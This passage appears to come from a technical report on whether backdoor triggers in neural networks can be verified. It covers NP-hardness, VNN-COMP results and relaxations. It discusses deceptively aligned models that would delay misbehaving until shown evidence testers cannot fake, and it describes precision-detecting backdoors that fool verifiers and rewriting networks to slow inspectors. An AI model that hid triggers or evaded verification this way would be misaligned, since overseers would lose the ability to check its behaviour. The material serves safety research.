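The noise level is 2^−11, or about 0.0005, while the original weights range up to 1 in size. Changing a weight changes the output by at most twice as much at any allowed input. Soltanalian adds up the limits for all the weights and constants and gets at most 23m. The average size of Z is about 0.8, so the bound on the total change averages at most about 0.8 × 23m / 2048, or 0.009m, plus a tiny amount for rounding. This is well below the margin of m/60, or about 0.017m. Because the bound is a sum of many independent terms, it is rarely far from its average. The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about 0.0003 for 64 clauses and 4 × 10^−44 for 800.

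Suppose that a sound and complete verifier ran in expected polynomial time on every network with this noise added. An algorithm could then decide which kind of formula it was given by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time. The verifier would fail to finish with probability at most 1%. Sampling the noise on a real computer adds at most another 1% to the probability of an error, and the chance that the noise itself changes the answer is much smaller. This would put all of NP inside BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most complexity theorists expect that NP is not contained in BPP, in which case no such verifier exists.

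The theorem does not imply that every hard network stays hard under noise. In one experiment, Soltanalian built networks from copies of the eight-clause network and measured the noise level at which the proof's guarantee still held half the time. This level was about 0.0011 for both a single copy and 128 copies when every copy had an unsatisfiable formula, but it fell to 0.0000085 when only one of the 128 copies did. The proof's guarantee therefore fails at much lower noise levels in a network where a single clause decides the answer.

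Soltanalian's theorem shows that random noise in the weights is not enough to guarantee fast verification. Any guarantee for trained networks would have to use some other property that training gives them. The theorem does not rule out fast algorithms for special kinds of networks, such as those with few inputs or with wide margins that come from training. Soltanalian also states that the theorem does not predict how long a verifier takes on trained networks, and that the experiments are not evidence that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

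### How many linear regions trained networks have

One such property could be a small number of linear regions, because the exhaustive search described earlier solves one linear program for each.

A straight line through the input space crosses far fewer regions of a trained network than it could. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a line crosses at most as many regions as the product of the layer widths after adding 1 to each. For three hidden layers of 32 units, this limit is 33^3, or 35,937. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) trained a network of that size on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and found that the count stayed close to 96, the number of units.

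Hanin and Rolnick explain that each unit creates a boundary wherever its weighted sum, including an added constant, crosses zero. A unit can create many boundaries along a line only if its weighted sum crosses the same level many times. With ordinary random starting weights, the sum changes at a moderate rate and the constant is random, so the total typically crosses zero only a few times. They prove that the average number of regions along a line segment at the start of training is proportional to the number of units, however the units are arranged in layers. In their experiments on MNIST, the count dipped early in training and then recovered, but stayed within a small factor of the number of units.

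Hanin and Rolnick tested whether a task that requires a more complicated function produces more regions by training the 96-unit network to memorize random labels for points in a plane. Their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions at the start. The number rose as the network memorized more points, but never by more than a small factor. With the largest number of points, the network essentially failed to learn.

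These low counts do not carry over to the whole input space. When a network has at least as many units as inputs, the general theorem in the same paper limits the average number of regions per unit volume to (T · u)^d / d!, where u is the number of units, d is the number of inputs and T depends on the starting weights. With fewer units than inputs, the limit is 2^u, the number of possible on-off patterns. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the limit for 96 units is 2^96 regions, or about 8 × 10^28. For 10,000 units and T = 1, it is about 10^1,205 per unit volume. Counts along a line or a plane miss this growth because each additional input gives the regions another direction in which to divide.

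Later measurements suggest that training often reduces the number of regions, but for more than one reason. Qi and colleagues counted every region within a bounded part of the input space for small trained networks. They kept the architecture fixed, so the maximum number of regions stayed the same, and made the task harder by adding more randomly labeled points. The number of regions fell sharply. In the hardest cases, the networks also often failed to form useful boundaries between the classes. A low count in those cases is a sign that training failed, so it is weak evidence that networks that have learned a difficult task well have few regions.

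*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) studies how densely the boundaries between linear regions are packed near the data. It proves that this density is low when the weight matrices have low rank, which means roughly that each layer passes on only a few independent combinations of its inputs. Training tends to favor such matrices. The paper also replicates earlier experiments in which the number of regions near the training data drops late in training, at about the time the network becomes more robust to adversarial examples. But its density measure is an average over the data, so a dormant behavior around an unusual input would barely affect it.

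The low counts also result partly from how people usually initialize and train networks. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, design a network with one input and four units per layer in which each layer folds the interval from 0 to 1 in two. The first layer's output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and each further layer doubles the number of linear pieces. A 20-layer network therefore has about a million pieces with only 80 units. Training adjusts the positions of the folds instead of the individual weights, so the pieces cannot disappear. On simple one-dimensional curves, five-layer versions had errors orders of magnitude smaller than ordinary networks of the same size. A different training method could therefore make networks with very many regions common.

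A large number of regions does not make the trigger question hard, either. Take the network with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 that outputs

> ReLU(x1 − 1/2) + ReLU(x2 − 1/2) + … + ReLU(x1000 − 1/2).

It has 2^1000 regions, one for each way of choosing which inputs are above 1/2, but its largest output is clearly 500, reached when every input is 1. The literal units in Soltanalian's network divide the space in the same way, into at least 2^n regions for n variables. That network is hard to verify because its clauses link the inputs, so the best value for one input depends on the others. A small number of regions would show that a network is easy to verify, but a network with many regions may be easy or hard.

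### What training could make hard

There is some reason to expect that ordinary training rarely builds networks like those in the hardness proofs, because gradient descent changes the weights to improve the outputs on the training data. If part of a network has zero output and zero gradient on all of that data, it gets no signal that could shape it into a particular formula. The final unit in Wurm's network is such a part when no training example satisfies the formula. The dormant behavior in the GPT-4o model trained on fish recipes had a simple trigger that a person could guess, the topic of fishing. But known examples are a biased sample, because researchers can only report the triggers they have found.

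The argument is weaker for a model with general abilities, because a hard formula can be in the prompt instead of the weights. Suppose a language model has learned to check reliably whether an assignment satisfies a 3-SAT formula. Let the allowed inputs be all prompts that state one particular formula followed by an assignment to its variables, and let the behavior be the answer "satisfied". Some allowed prompt triggers this behavior exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for answering every such question about this one model would therefore also decide satisfiability quickly, at least for formulas short enough for the model to read and check.

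The model in this example could have come from ordinary training. Its weights could also be simple by every measure above, because checking an assignment is an easy computation. So premise 4 is right in the sense that training does not make every trigger question easy. The more kinds of evidence a model can check correctly, the more hard questions there are about its behavior.

However, answering "satisfied" is harmless. The hardness would matter for safety if a dangerous behavior depended on a check of this kind, as in Hubinger's example of the prime factors. A model that can multiply large numbers can already check such factors, but ordinary training data contain no obvious reason to make misbehavior depend on that check. Deceptive alignment could provide one, because a deceptive system would do best to wait to misbehave until it saw evidence that its testers could not fake.

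## How far exact verifiers get on trained networks

Soltanalian proved that random noise on the weights does not guarantee fast verification, but the proof is about networks that an adversary designed. Running verifiers on trained networks and seeing how often they finish tests the fourth premise more directly, and researchers do this each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning program settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%) under an average time limit of about 140 seconds, though its method still takes exponential time in the worst case.

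### Branch and bound by hand

The leading verifiers use *branch and bound*. They compute an upper limit on the output over all allowed inputs. If the limit is too high to rule out the behavior, they divide the problem into cases and compute a new limit for each one. A network with three ReLU units is enough to show the steps. Its two inputs, x and y, both lie between 0 and 1, and its units compute

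> h1 = ReLU(x + y − 1), h2 = ReLU(x − y), h3 = ReLU(x + y + 1).

The output is 2·h1 + 2·h2 − h3 + 1, and the behavior is an output above 1.5.

The verifier first bounds each unit's weighted sum. For h1 and h2, the sum lies between −1 and 1, so each unit may be active or inactive. For h3, it lies between 1 and 3, so h3 is active on every allowed input. A unit whose sum stays on one side of zero for every allowed input is *stable*. The verifier can replace h3 with x + y + 1, which simplifies the output to 2·h1 + 2·h2 − x − y and leaves only h1 and h2 undecided.

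The next step is to find an upper limit on the output. The crudest method, interval arithmetic, takes the worst value of each term separately. Since h1 and h2 are at most 1, and x and y are at least 0, the output is at most 4. No input reaches all of these extremes at once, so this limit is far too high. *Linear bound propagation* gives a tighter limit because it tracks how each term depends on the inputs. When s is between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is at most (s + 1)/2, the straight line that rises from 0 at s = −1 to 1 at s = 1. Therefore h1 is at most (x + y)/2 and h2 is at most (x − y + 1)/2. Substituting these into the output formula gives a limit of x − y + 1, which is at most 2.

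That still doesn't rule out 1.5, so the verifier splits an undecided unit, here h2, into an active and an inactive case. In each case, an exact formula for h2 replaces the approximation.

| Case | The output is at most | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | x − y + 1 | 2 | split h2 |
| h2 inactive | 0 | 0 | no trigger |
| h2 active | 2x − 2y | 2 | split h1 |
| h2 active, h1 inactive | x − 3y | 1 | no trigger |
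| h2 active, h1 active | 3x − y − 2 | 1 | no trigger |

The search ends with three cases that cover every allowed input, and none allows an output above 1.5, so the table proves that the network has no trigger. With interval arithmetic alone, the case "h2 inactive" would have a limit of 2 and would need another split.

If the behavior were an output above 0.9, the input x = 1, y = 0 would trigger it. That input maximizes the first limit, x − y + 1, and running the network on it gives an output of 1. Several verifiers also run a gradient search for triggers before they start splitting.

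Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because, once a verifier has split every undecided unit, one linear program per case gives the exact maximum. But k undecided units can lead to 2^k cases. The running time depends on how many units are undecided and how early the upper bounds become low enough to close a case.

The winner in both 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN, works mainly by computing tighter limits. Deeper networks also require a line below each undecided ReLU function, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. The program tunes these slopes with gradient steps. It also uses the condition that defines each case, such as x ≤ y when h2 is inactive, which the calculation above ignored. Most of this computation runs on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT, another strong program, uses a technique from satisfiability solvers. When it finds that a combination of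 unit states is impossible, it records that combination and skips later cases that contain it. When a network is small, PyRAT splits the ranges of the inputs instead of the states of the units.

### From collision avoidance to the competition

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex in 2017 on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the relative position and speeds of two aircraft, and five outputs that score possible turn advisories. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This property covers a large region of encounters, not only small changes to one encounter.

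The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs answered all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for many of them. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, but no hardware could try all 2^300 (about 2 × 10^90) patterns of active and inactive units.

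*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven programs on 16 main sets of questions. α,β-CROWN answered 2,575 of 2,699 questions, or 95%, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. The 2026 edition had 13 programs and 24 main sets. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108 answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

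The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on eight of the 2026 sets. "Inputs" counts the numbers that can vary.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | No trigger | Trigger found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-input test networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
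| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Edoardo Manino built the 3-SAT networks using the same idea as the hardness proofs, from random formulas with known answers and up to 100 variables. Four programs gave the right answer on all 100 networks. This is consistent with worst-case hardness, which allows many instances to be easy, and satisfiability solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily.

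The overall share of 94% depends on which questions were included, so it is not an estimate for a typical trained network. Nearly a third of the questions are about the tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the share falls to 91%. People who propose questions also tend to choose networks that existing programs can handle, since a set that nobody can solve does not separate the contestants, and this raises the share. The designers of the CIFAR-100 set lowered it by removing the photographs that simple linear bounds could already verify.

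Ordinary training can also produce networks on which these methods do poorly, such as the binarized networks, whose weights or activations take only the values 1 and −1. No program proved that a trigger was absent for any of the 45 questions. Many of the questions do have triggers, so it is unclear how hard it is to prove that none exists, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found more than one trigger.

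Progress has been uneven. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of answers from α,β-CROWN rose from 129 to 160 out of 200 on the CIFAR-100 set but fell from 125 to 123 on the vision transformers.

The results of a deliberately simple program called SuperSimple give some idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple runs a gradient search, computes linear bounds once for the whole set of allowed inputs, and gives up if neither settles the question. It answered 1,551 questions, about half as many as α,β-CROWN. Many questions about trained networks can therefore be answered without an exponential search.

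### What makes a question easy

Most questions about image classifiers concern a small box around one photograph, in which each pixel can change by a few gray levels. In a smaller box, every weighted sum varies less, so more units are stable. In the worked example, suppose x lies between 0.8 and 1, and y between 0.3 and 0.5. The sum for h1 lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the sum for h2 between 0.3 and 0.7. All three units are active throughout the box, so the output is exactly 3x − y − 2, and the verifier can compute its maximum, 0.7, without any splits.

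A tool called ReluSplitter provides evidence that stable units matter in themselves. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable units. One can do something similar to h3 in the worked example, because

> x + y + 1 = ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(1 − x − y) + 2.

The right-hand side replaces one stable unit with two undecided ones. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen used ReluSplitter to make harder versions of older competition questions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still answered all 120 questions in the 2026 set, but PyRAT answered only 94 and SuperSimple 52. How hard a network is to verify therefore depends partly on how it is written, and a supplier could slow down inspectors by rewriting a network without changing its outputs.

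Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify. *Certified training* computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small box around each training example and penalizes the network when those bounds don't rule out a wrong answer. This favors networks whose outputs change little within the box and whose units are mostly stable there. MTL-IBP, a recent method, uses interval arithmetic to compute this penalty and adds a penalty for mistakes on adversarial examples.

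Training networks to be easier to verify lowers their accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the class.

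| Images, permitted change per pixel value | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

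Ordinary image classifiers get more than 95% on CIFAR-10. Requiring a guarantee against changes of two gray levels lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points, and requiring one against eight gray levels lowers it by nearly forty. Even then, the guarantee covers only some of the images. Accuracy and verifiability can also conflict, as in the first two rows, where the wider network classifies more images correctly but has lower certified accuracy and more than twice as many timeouts.

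Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out. Kaulen then made a competition set of 60 questions in which slow cases were heavily overrepresented, and α,β-CROWN answered 38 of them under a shorter time limit. The first figure describes networks that Kaulen trained for verification, and the second describes mostly the hardest cases from those networks, so neither is a general success rate.

Certified training is also weak against dormant behaviors. It makes a network stable and predictable near the training examples, but a trigger that resembles none of them lies outside all the boxes, where the training does not directly limit the network's behavior.

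### The distance to a language model

The number of weights in a network is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. The largest of the two-input test networks has 67 million weights, most of them zero, and several programs found its maximum over the whole square of allowed inputs to the accuracy they needed. With only two inputs, a verifier can cut the square into pieces small enough to give tight bounds. A vision transformer with about 70,000 weights and 3,072 inputs is much harder. A language model with 100 billion weights is about 700 times as large as VGG-16, the largest network in the table at 138 million, but that ratio doesn't measure how much harder it would be to verify.

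Part of the reason is attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different tokens. An attention head computes a *query* vector from one token and a *key* vector from each token available to it. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of other vectors computed from the tokens. When both the query and the keys can vary, the scores contain products of unknowns. Fixing which ReLU units are active then no longer makes the network linear, so the verifier has to keep splitting numerical ranges into smaller ones.

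*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the largest output of a single attention head in a given direction is NP-hard when the token vectors can vary within boxes, even for two tokens. The hardness comes from the products of the query and the keys, and if the query is fixed, the exact maximum can be computed in polynomial time.

The maximum is also easy to compute if each token has a fixed list of alternatives, which is closer to how prompts vary. For a fixed query, the head's output is a ratio of two sums with one term per token. To check whether the ratio can exceed some value r, one multiplies through by the denominator and picks the best alternative for each token separately. Repeating this for different values of r and for each possible query gives the maximum. This works for one head on its own, but in a later layer the vectors each depend on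 many tokens, so one can no longer choose the tokens separately.

Ataei tested approximate bounds on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. These bounds were typically four to twenty times as tight as those from linear bound propagation. But each test covered only how one head's output responds to changes in its input vectors, so it did not verify a property of the whole model.

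For complete transformers, the competition's vision models are a better guide. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. They classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each question allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 cases safe, within 100 seconds each. Another program, ACT, reported that all 200 were safe, but this result is hard to trust. ACT gave ten wrong answers or invalid triggers elsewhere in the competition, and the designers had removed the images with known triggers, so a program that always answered "safe" would also have had a perfect score on this set.

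The competition also includes much larger networks that contain transformers. One set combines an image generator with a second network that checks the generated image, with versions ranging from 500,000 to 68 million weights. α,β-CROWN answered 20 of the set's 21 questions, but only five inputs can vary: a distance and four numbers that control the scene. Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 method aimed at large GPT models, so the field is not limited to the network sizes in the competition.

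The largest difference is the set of allowed inputs. A box that allows changes of up to 1/255 around a CIFAR-10 image has a width of 2/255 in each of 3,072 dimensions. Covering all possible images would take about 10^6,468 such boxes, so proofs for all 10,000 test images would leave almost the entire input space unchecked.

Small boxes exclude even simple backdoor triggers. A 3-by-3 patch that turns black pixels white changes 27 values across their full range, so it lies far outside such a box. A verifier could instead let those 27 values vary freely and keep the rest of the photograph fixed. This check would be useful, but it would cover only one photograph and one position of the patch.

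Some verified properties cover every input of interest. In one set of competition problems, verifiers had to decide whether a controller's safety certificate holds over its whole range of operation, and three programs settled all 12. But the systems in this set have only two to six inputs, whereas a twenty-token prompt enters a language model as twenty long vectors.

The sentence classifiers come closest to a question about language. Their designers used a language model to turn sentences and their paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers, then drew a box around each group. Each question is whether a small classifier gives the desired class throughout a box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 questions, but the network it verified has only 128 hidden units and does not include the language model that produced the numbers. Some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a trigger there may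 be impossible to write. The box may also miss paraphrases that the designers did not think of.

These results are good evidence against premise 4 for the networks and questions that verifiers already handle, but weak evidence about a large language model and all possible prompts. No competition question combines a large transformer, many varying inputs and such a wide set of possible inputs.

### Proofs about exact numbers and networks that round

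Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In double precision, computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because the format can't represent 2^53 + 1 and rounds it to 2^53. Computing 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because the proof still applies only to the exact network. Parallel hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so a deployed network may give different outputs for the same input.

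An attacker can exploit this. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior in response. Every verifier they tested failed to give correct bounds for the deployed versions. A simple detector could compute 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which is 1 in exact arithmetic and in double precision but 0 in single precision. If the network subtracts this value from 1, multiplies the result by a huge weight and adds it to the score of one class, it behaves normally in exact arithmetic but chooses that class for every input in single precision.

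Such a backdoor depends on the machine, not on the prompt or the image. A verifier can catch it only if N in the trigger question is the function that the deployed machine computes, and if the verifier accounts for how that machine orders and rounds its calculations. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because its rounding errors have known limits.

Rounding is less of a problem for a network that nobody built to exploit it. If a verifier proves that an output stays at least 0.1 below the threshold, and rounding can change it by at most 0.01, then the deployed network's output also stays below the threshold. But this requires a reliable bound on the rounding error, and many proofs leave only a small margin.

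Rounding has caused disputes in the competition. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same proposed trigger could pass the behavior test on one machine and fail it on another, so they scored the 2025 results twice, exactly and with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich. In 2026, the organizers required every trigger to satisfy the input conditions exactly. A program still got full points for a trigger whose output missed the behavior test by no more than 0.0001, but the organizers did not count that trigger as evidence against a program that had declared the network safe.

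Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. α,β-CROWN gave its only incorrect answer of the main 2026 competition on a set of networks in which the designers had hidden triggers that gradient searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect answers or invalid triggers across all sets. A false claim that no trigger exists may go unnoticed until another program finds a trigger, so the organizers hope eventually to require a proof of every such claim that a separate program can check.

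## Whether approximate guarantees are easier to obtain

Exact verifiers cannot yet determine whether any prompt in a wide set triggers a given behavior in a large language model, so developers have to rely on weaker guarantees. The fifth premise of the skeptical argument is that no weaker guarantee is good enough. Whether that is true depends on how the guarantee is weakened. A method may estimate the largest possible output instead of computing it, prove only some safe networks safe and return "unknown" for the others, or limit how often a behavior occurs without ruling it out.

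### Estimating the largest output

Suppose the behavior is an output above some threshold. An algorithm that always estimated the largest output to within 10% would settle every case in which the maximum is not close to the threshold. But Froese and colleagues state that estimating the maximum is NP-hard, even if the estimate is allowed to be off by a factor of a billion.

Estimating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability, because the estimate must distinguish zero from a positive number. In Wurm's network, the final unit has a maximum output of 1 if the formula is satisfiable and always outputs 0 if it is not. An algorithm whose estimate always lies between a billionth of the maximum and the maximum itself would return at least a billionth for a satisfiable formula and exactly 0 for an unsatisfiable one, so it would decide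 satisfiability. Restricting the number of inputs does not easily avoid this difficulty, because the estimation problem is also W-hard in that number.

This argument works only because one of the two possible maxima is zero. If we add 1 to the output, the maxima become 2 and 1, and an algorithm that always returns 1 is within a factor of 2. Soltanalian's network for the result about noise is a better test because its maximum is never near zero. The maximum is a third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, so for m clauses the maximum lies between 7m/24 and m/3. An algorithm that returns 7m/24 without reading the formula is therefore at most 12.5% too low. Håstad's theorem implies that guaranteeing a smaller error, by any fixed margin, is NP-hard.

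Some networks allow useful estimates. Soltanalian also describes an unweighted version of the graph network that Froese and colleagues used to prove hardness for one hidden layer. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and it outputs the sum of |x_i − x_j| over all edges. As in the weighted version, fractional inputs never give a larger output than the best split of the vertices into two groups, so the maximum is the graph's *largest cut*, the largest number of edges that can run between two groups. For three vertices all joined to one another, the maximum is 2.

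The linear bounds from the previous section limit each |x_i − x_j| to 1, so they give 3 for this graph and the number of edges for any graph. That is never more than twice the true maximum, because assigning each vertex at random to one of two groups cuts half the edges on average. *Semidefinite programming*, an optimization method that takes more computation, gives a tighter bound. It assigns each vertex a vector of length 1 and replaces |x_i − x_j| with (1 − u_i · u_j)/2, which is 1 for opposite vectors and 0 for equal ones. For this graph, the sum is largest when the three vectors are 120 degrees apart. Each edge then contributes 0.75, so the bound is 2.25. Michel Goemans and David Williamson proved in 1995 that the true maximum is always at least 0.878 times the semidefinite bound.

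Until October 2026, complexity theorists had proved only that guaranteeing a ratio above 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. Hardness between 0.878 and 0.941 depended on Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable determines the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to tell systems where almost all constraints can hold together from systems where almost none can. OpenAI has now released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture with a machine-checked version. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof makes even slightly better estimates than those from semidefinite programming NP-hard for many optimization problems. For the graph networks, a fast verifier can always find an upper limit within 14% of the true maximum, and the proof implies that no fast verifier can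 guarantee a smaller error unless P equals NP.

The 14% figure applies only when every edge has a positive weight. The weighted network from Froese and colleagues also has edges with negative weights, which can cancel the positive ones. The maximum may then be zero, in which case no approximation factor is achievable.

### Estimating the distance to the nearest trigger

People who study adversarial examples often want to know the distance to the nearest trigger instead of a maximum. If the nearest trigger to a photograph is at distance r₀, a verifier might prove that there is none within a smaller distance r. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, measure distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. They prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep r₀/r below about ln n for every network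 with n units. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given list so that together they contain every element. A simplified version of the network has one input per set, and all inputs start at 0. Each input controls a switch that stays at 0 until the input passes 0.99, then rises to 1 as the input reaches 1. For each element, the network adds up the switches of the sets that contain it and caps the sum at 1. The behavior occurs when all these sums are 1, which requires raising the inputs for a collection of sets that covers every element, each by at least 0.99. The distance to the nearest trigger is therefore within 1% of the size of the smallest cover.

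For networks in general, the ratio can be far worse than ln n. Suppose we add one more input to Wurm's network for a formula with n variables, and this input causes the behavior by itself once it reaches a million times n. Measured from the point where every input is 0, the nearest trigger is at most n away if the formula is satisfiable and a million times n away if it is not. A fast algorithm that guaranteed any ratio below a million would therefore decide satisfiability.

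Weng and colleagues did much better than these limits on trained networks. On small networks, their algorithms proved distances within a factor of two or three of the exact values from Reluplex and ran more than 10,000 times as fast. On networks with more than 10,000 units, they could compare their results only with those of other approximate methods, so the true ratio is unknown. They also derived a lower bound on running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that argument failed when OpenAI's proof refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

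### Proofs that sometimes fail

A *relaxation*, such as linear bound propagation, replaces a problem with an easier one whose solution bounds the original answer from one side. If that bound does not rule out the behavior, the verifier returns "unknown" unless it goes on to split the problem into cases. NP-hardness does not rule out a fast method of this kind, because the method may fail to verify some safe networks. When it succeeds, its guarantee covers every allowed input, as an exact verifier's does. The user gives up the certainty of getting an answer, so premise 5 is not an objection to a relaxation that succeeds.

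How often relaxations fail depends on what information they discard. The most precise relaxation that treats each unit separately replaces y = ReLU(s), for s between −1 and 1, with three constraints: y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y ≤ (s + 1)/2. These enclose a triangle, so researchers call it the *triangle relaxation*. Faster verifiers simplify it further, but their "unknown" answers seem to result mainly from treating units separately, not from the added simplifications. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the best relaxation in this family exactly. For image classifiers, this barely narrowed the gap between the cases that verifiers could prove safe and the cases where an attack succeeded.

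*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no ReLU network computing the larger of two numbers, whatever its size, gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box of inputs. For example, a network can compute the larger of x and y as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The exact maximum on any box is easy to find without the relaxation. The larger of two numbers never falls when either of them rises, so it reaches its maximum at the corner where x and y are both largest.

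A better relaxation uses more information about the unit's inputs. Since x is at most 1, ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y, and substituting this gives the correct limit of 1. The triangle relaxation doesn't give this limit because it uses only the range of x − y, not how x − y depends on y. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives tighter constraints for single units and reports a substantial gain over the best method that the 2019 barrier allows. Other relaxations treat several units jointly.

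Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that such improvements always leave some networks out of reach. In their example, the first layer turns a square of inputs into pairs of numbers (u1, u2). One corner of the square gives (2, 0) and another gives (0, 2). The rest of the network outputs

> |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|,

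which is at least 1 for every pair that the inputs can produce. But linear constraints that allow both (2, 0) and (0, 2) also allow the point halfway between them, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time therefore cannot prove any lower limit above 0. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 makes the error 1,000.

A relaxation that covers several layers jointly can avoid this error, but Mao and colleagues prevent this by inserting layers that only pass the numbers along. They show that this works against every relaxation that covers at most a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, even 99%. The tightest relaxation of the whole network would give exact limits, but according to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, finding it is no easier than verification.

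Splitting removes the error in the example. If both first-layer units are active, u1 + u2 is at most 1, so the output, 2 − u1 − u2, is at least 1. If only one is active, the other value is 0 and contributes 1 by itself. If neither is active, the output is 2. Branch and bound removes error from relaxations in the same way, but it may need exponentially many cases. Mao and colleagues prove that the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases in the worst case than one that treats units separately, and that on some networks it needs exponentially fewer than a common method that treats them separately. But each case takes longer to compute, and they leave practical algorithms to later work.

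A wide safety margin does not guarantee that a fast relaxation will succeed. In the networks that Soltanalian's proof builds from unsatisfiable formulas, the largest output is at least 5% below the threshold. If P and NP differ, every fast and sound method returns "unknown" on some of these networks.

### How much clean tests prove

Developers can also settle for a low probability of failure. If a randomly chosen test input triggers the behavior with probability p, the probability that none of N independent tests triggers it is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN). If p is one in a million and N is 3 million, this is e^(−3), or about 5%. Three million tests without a trigger therefore show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. In general, finding a trigger of probability ε with confidence 1 − η takes about ln(1/η)/ε tests (Srivastava, 2026, *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box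 Safety Evaluation*).

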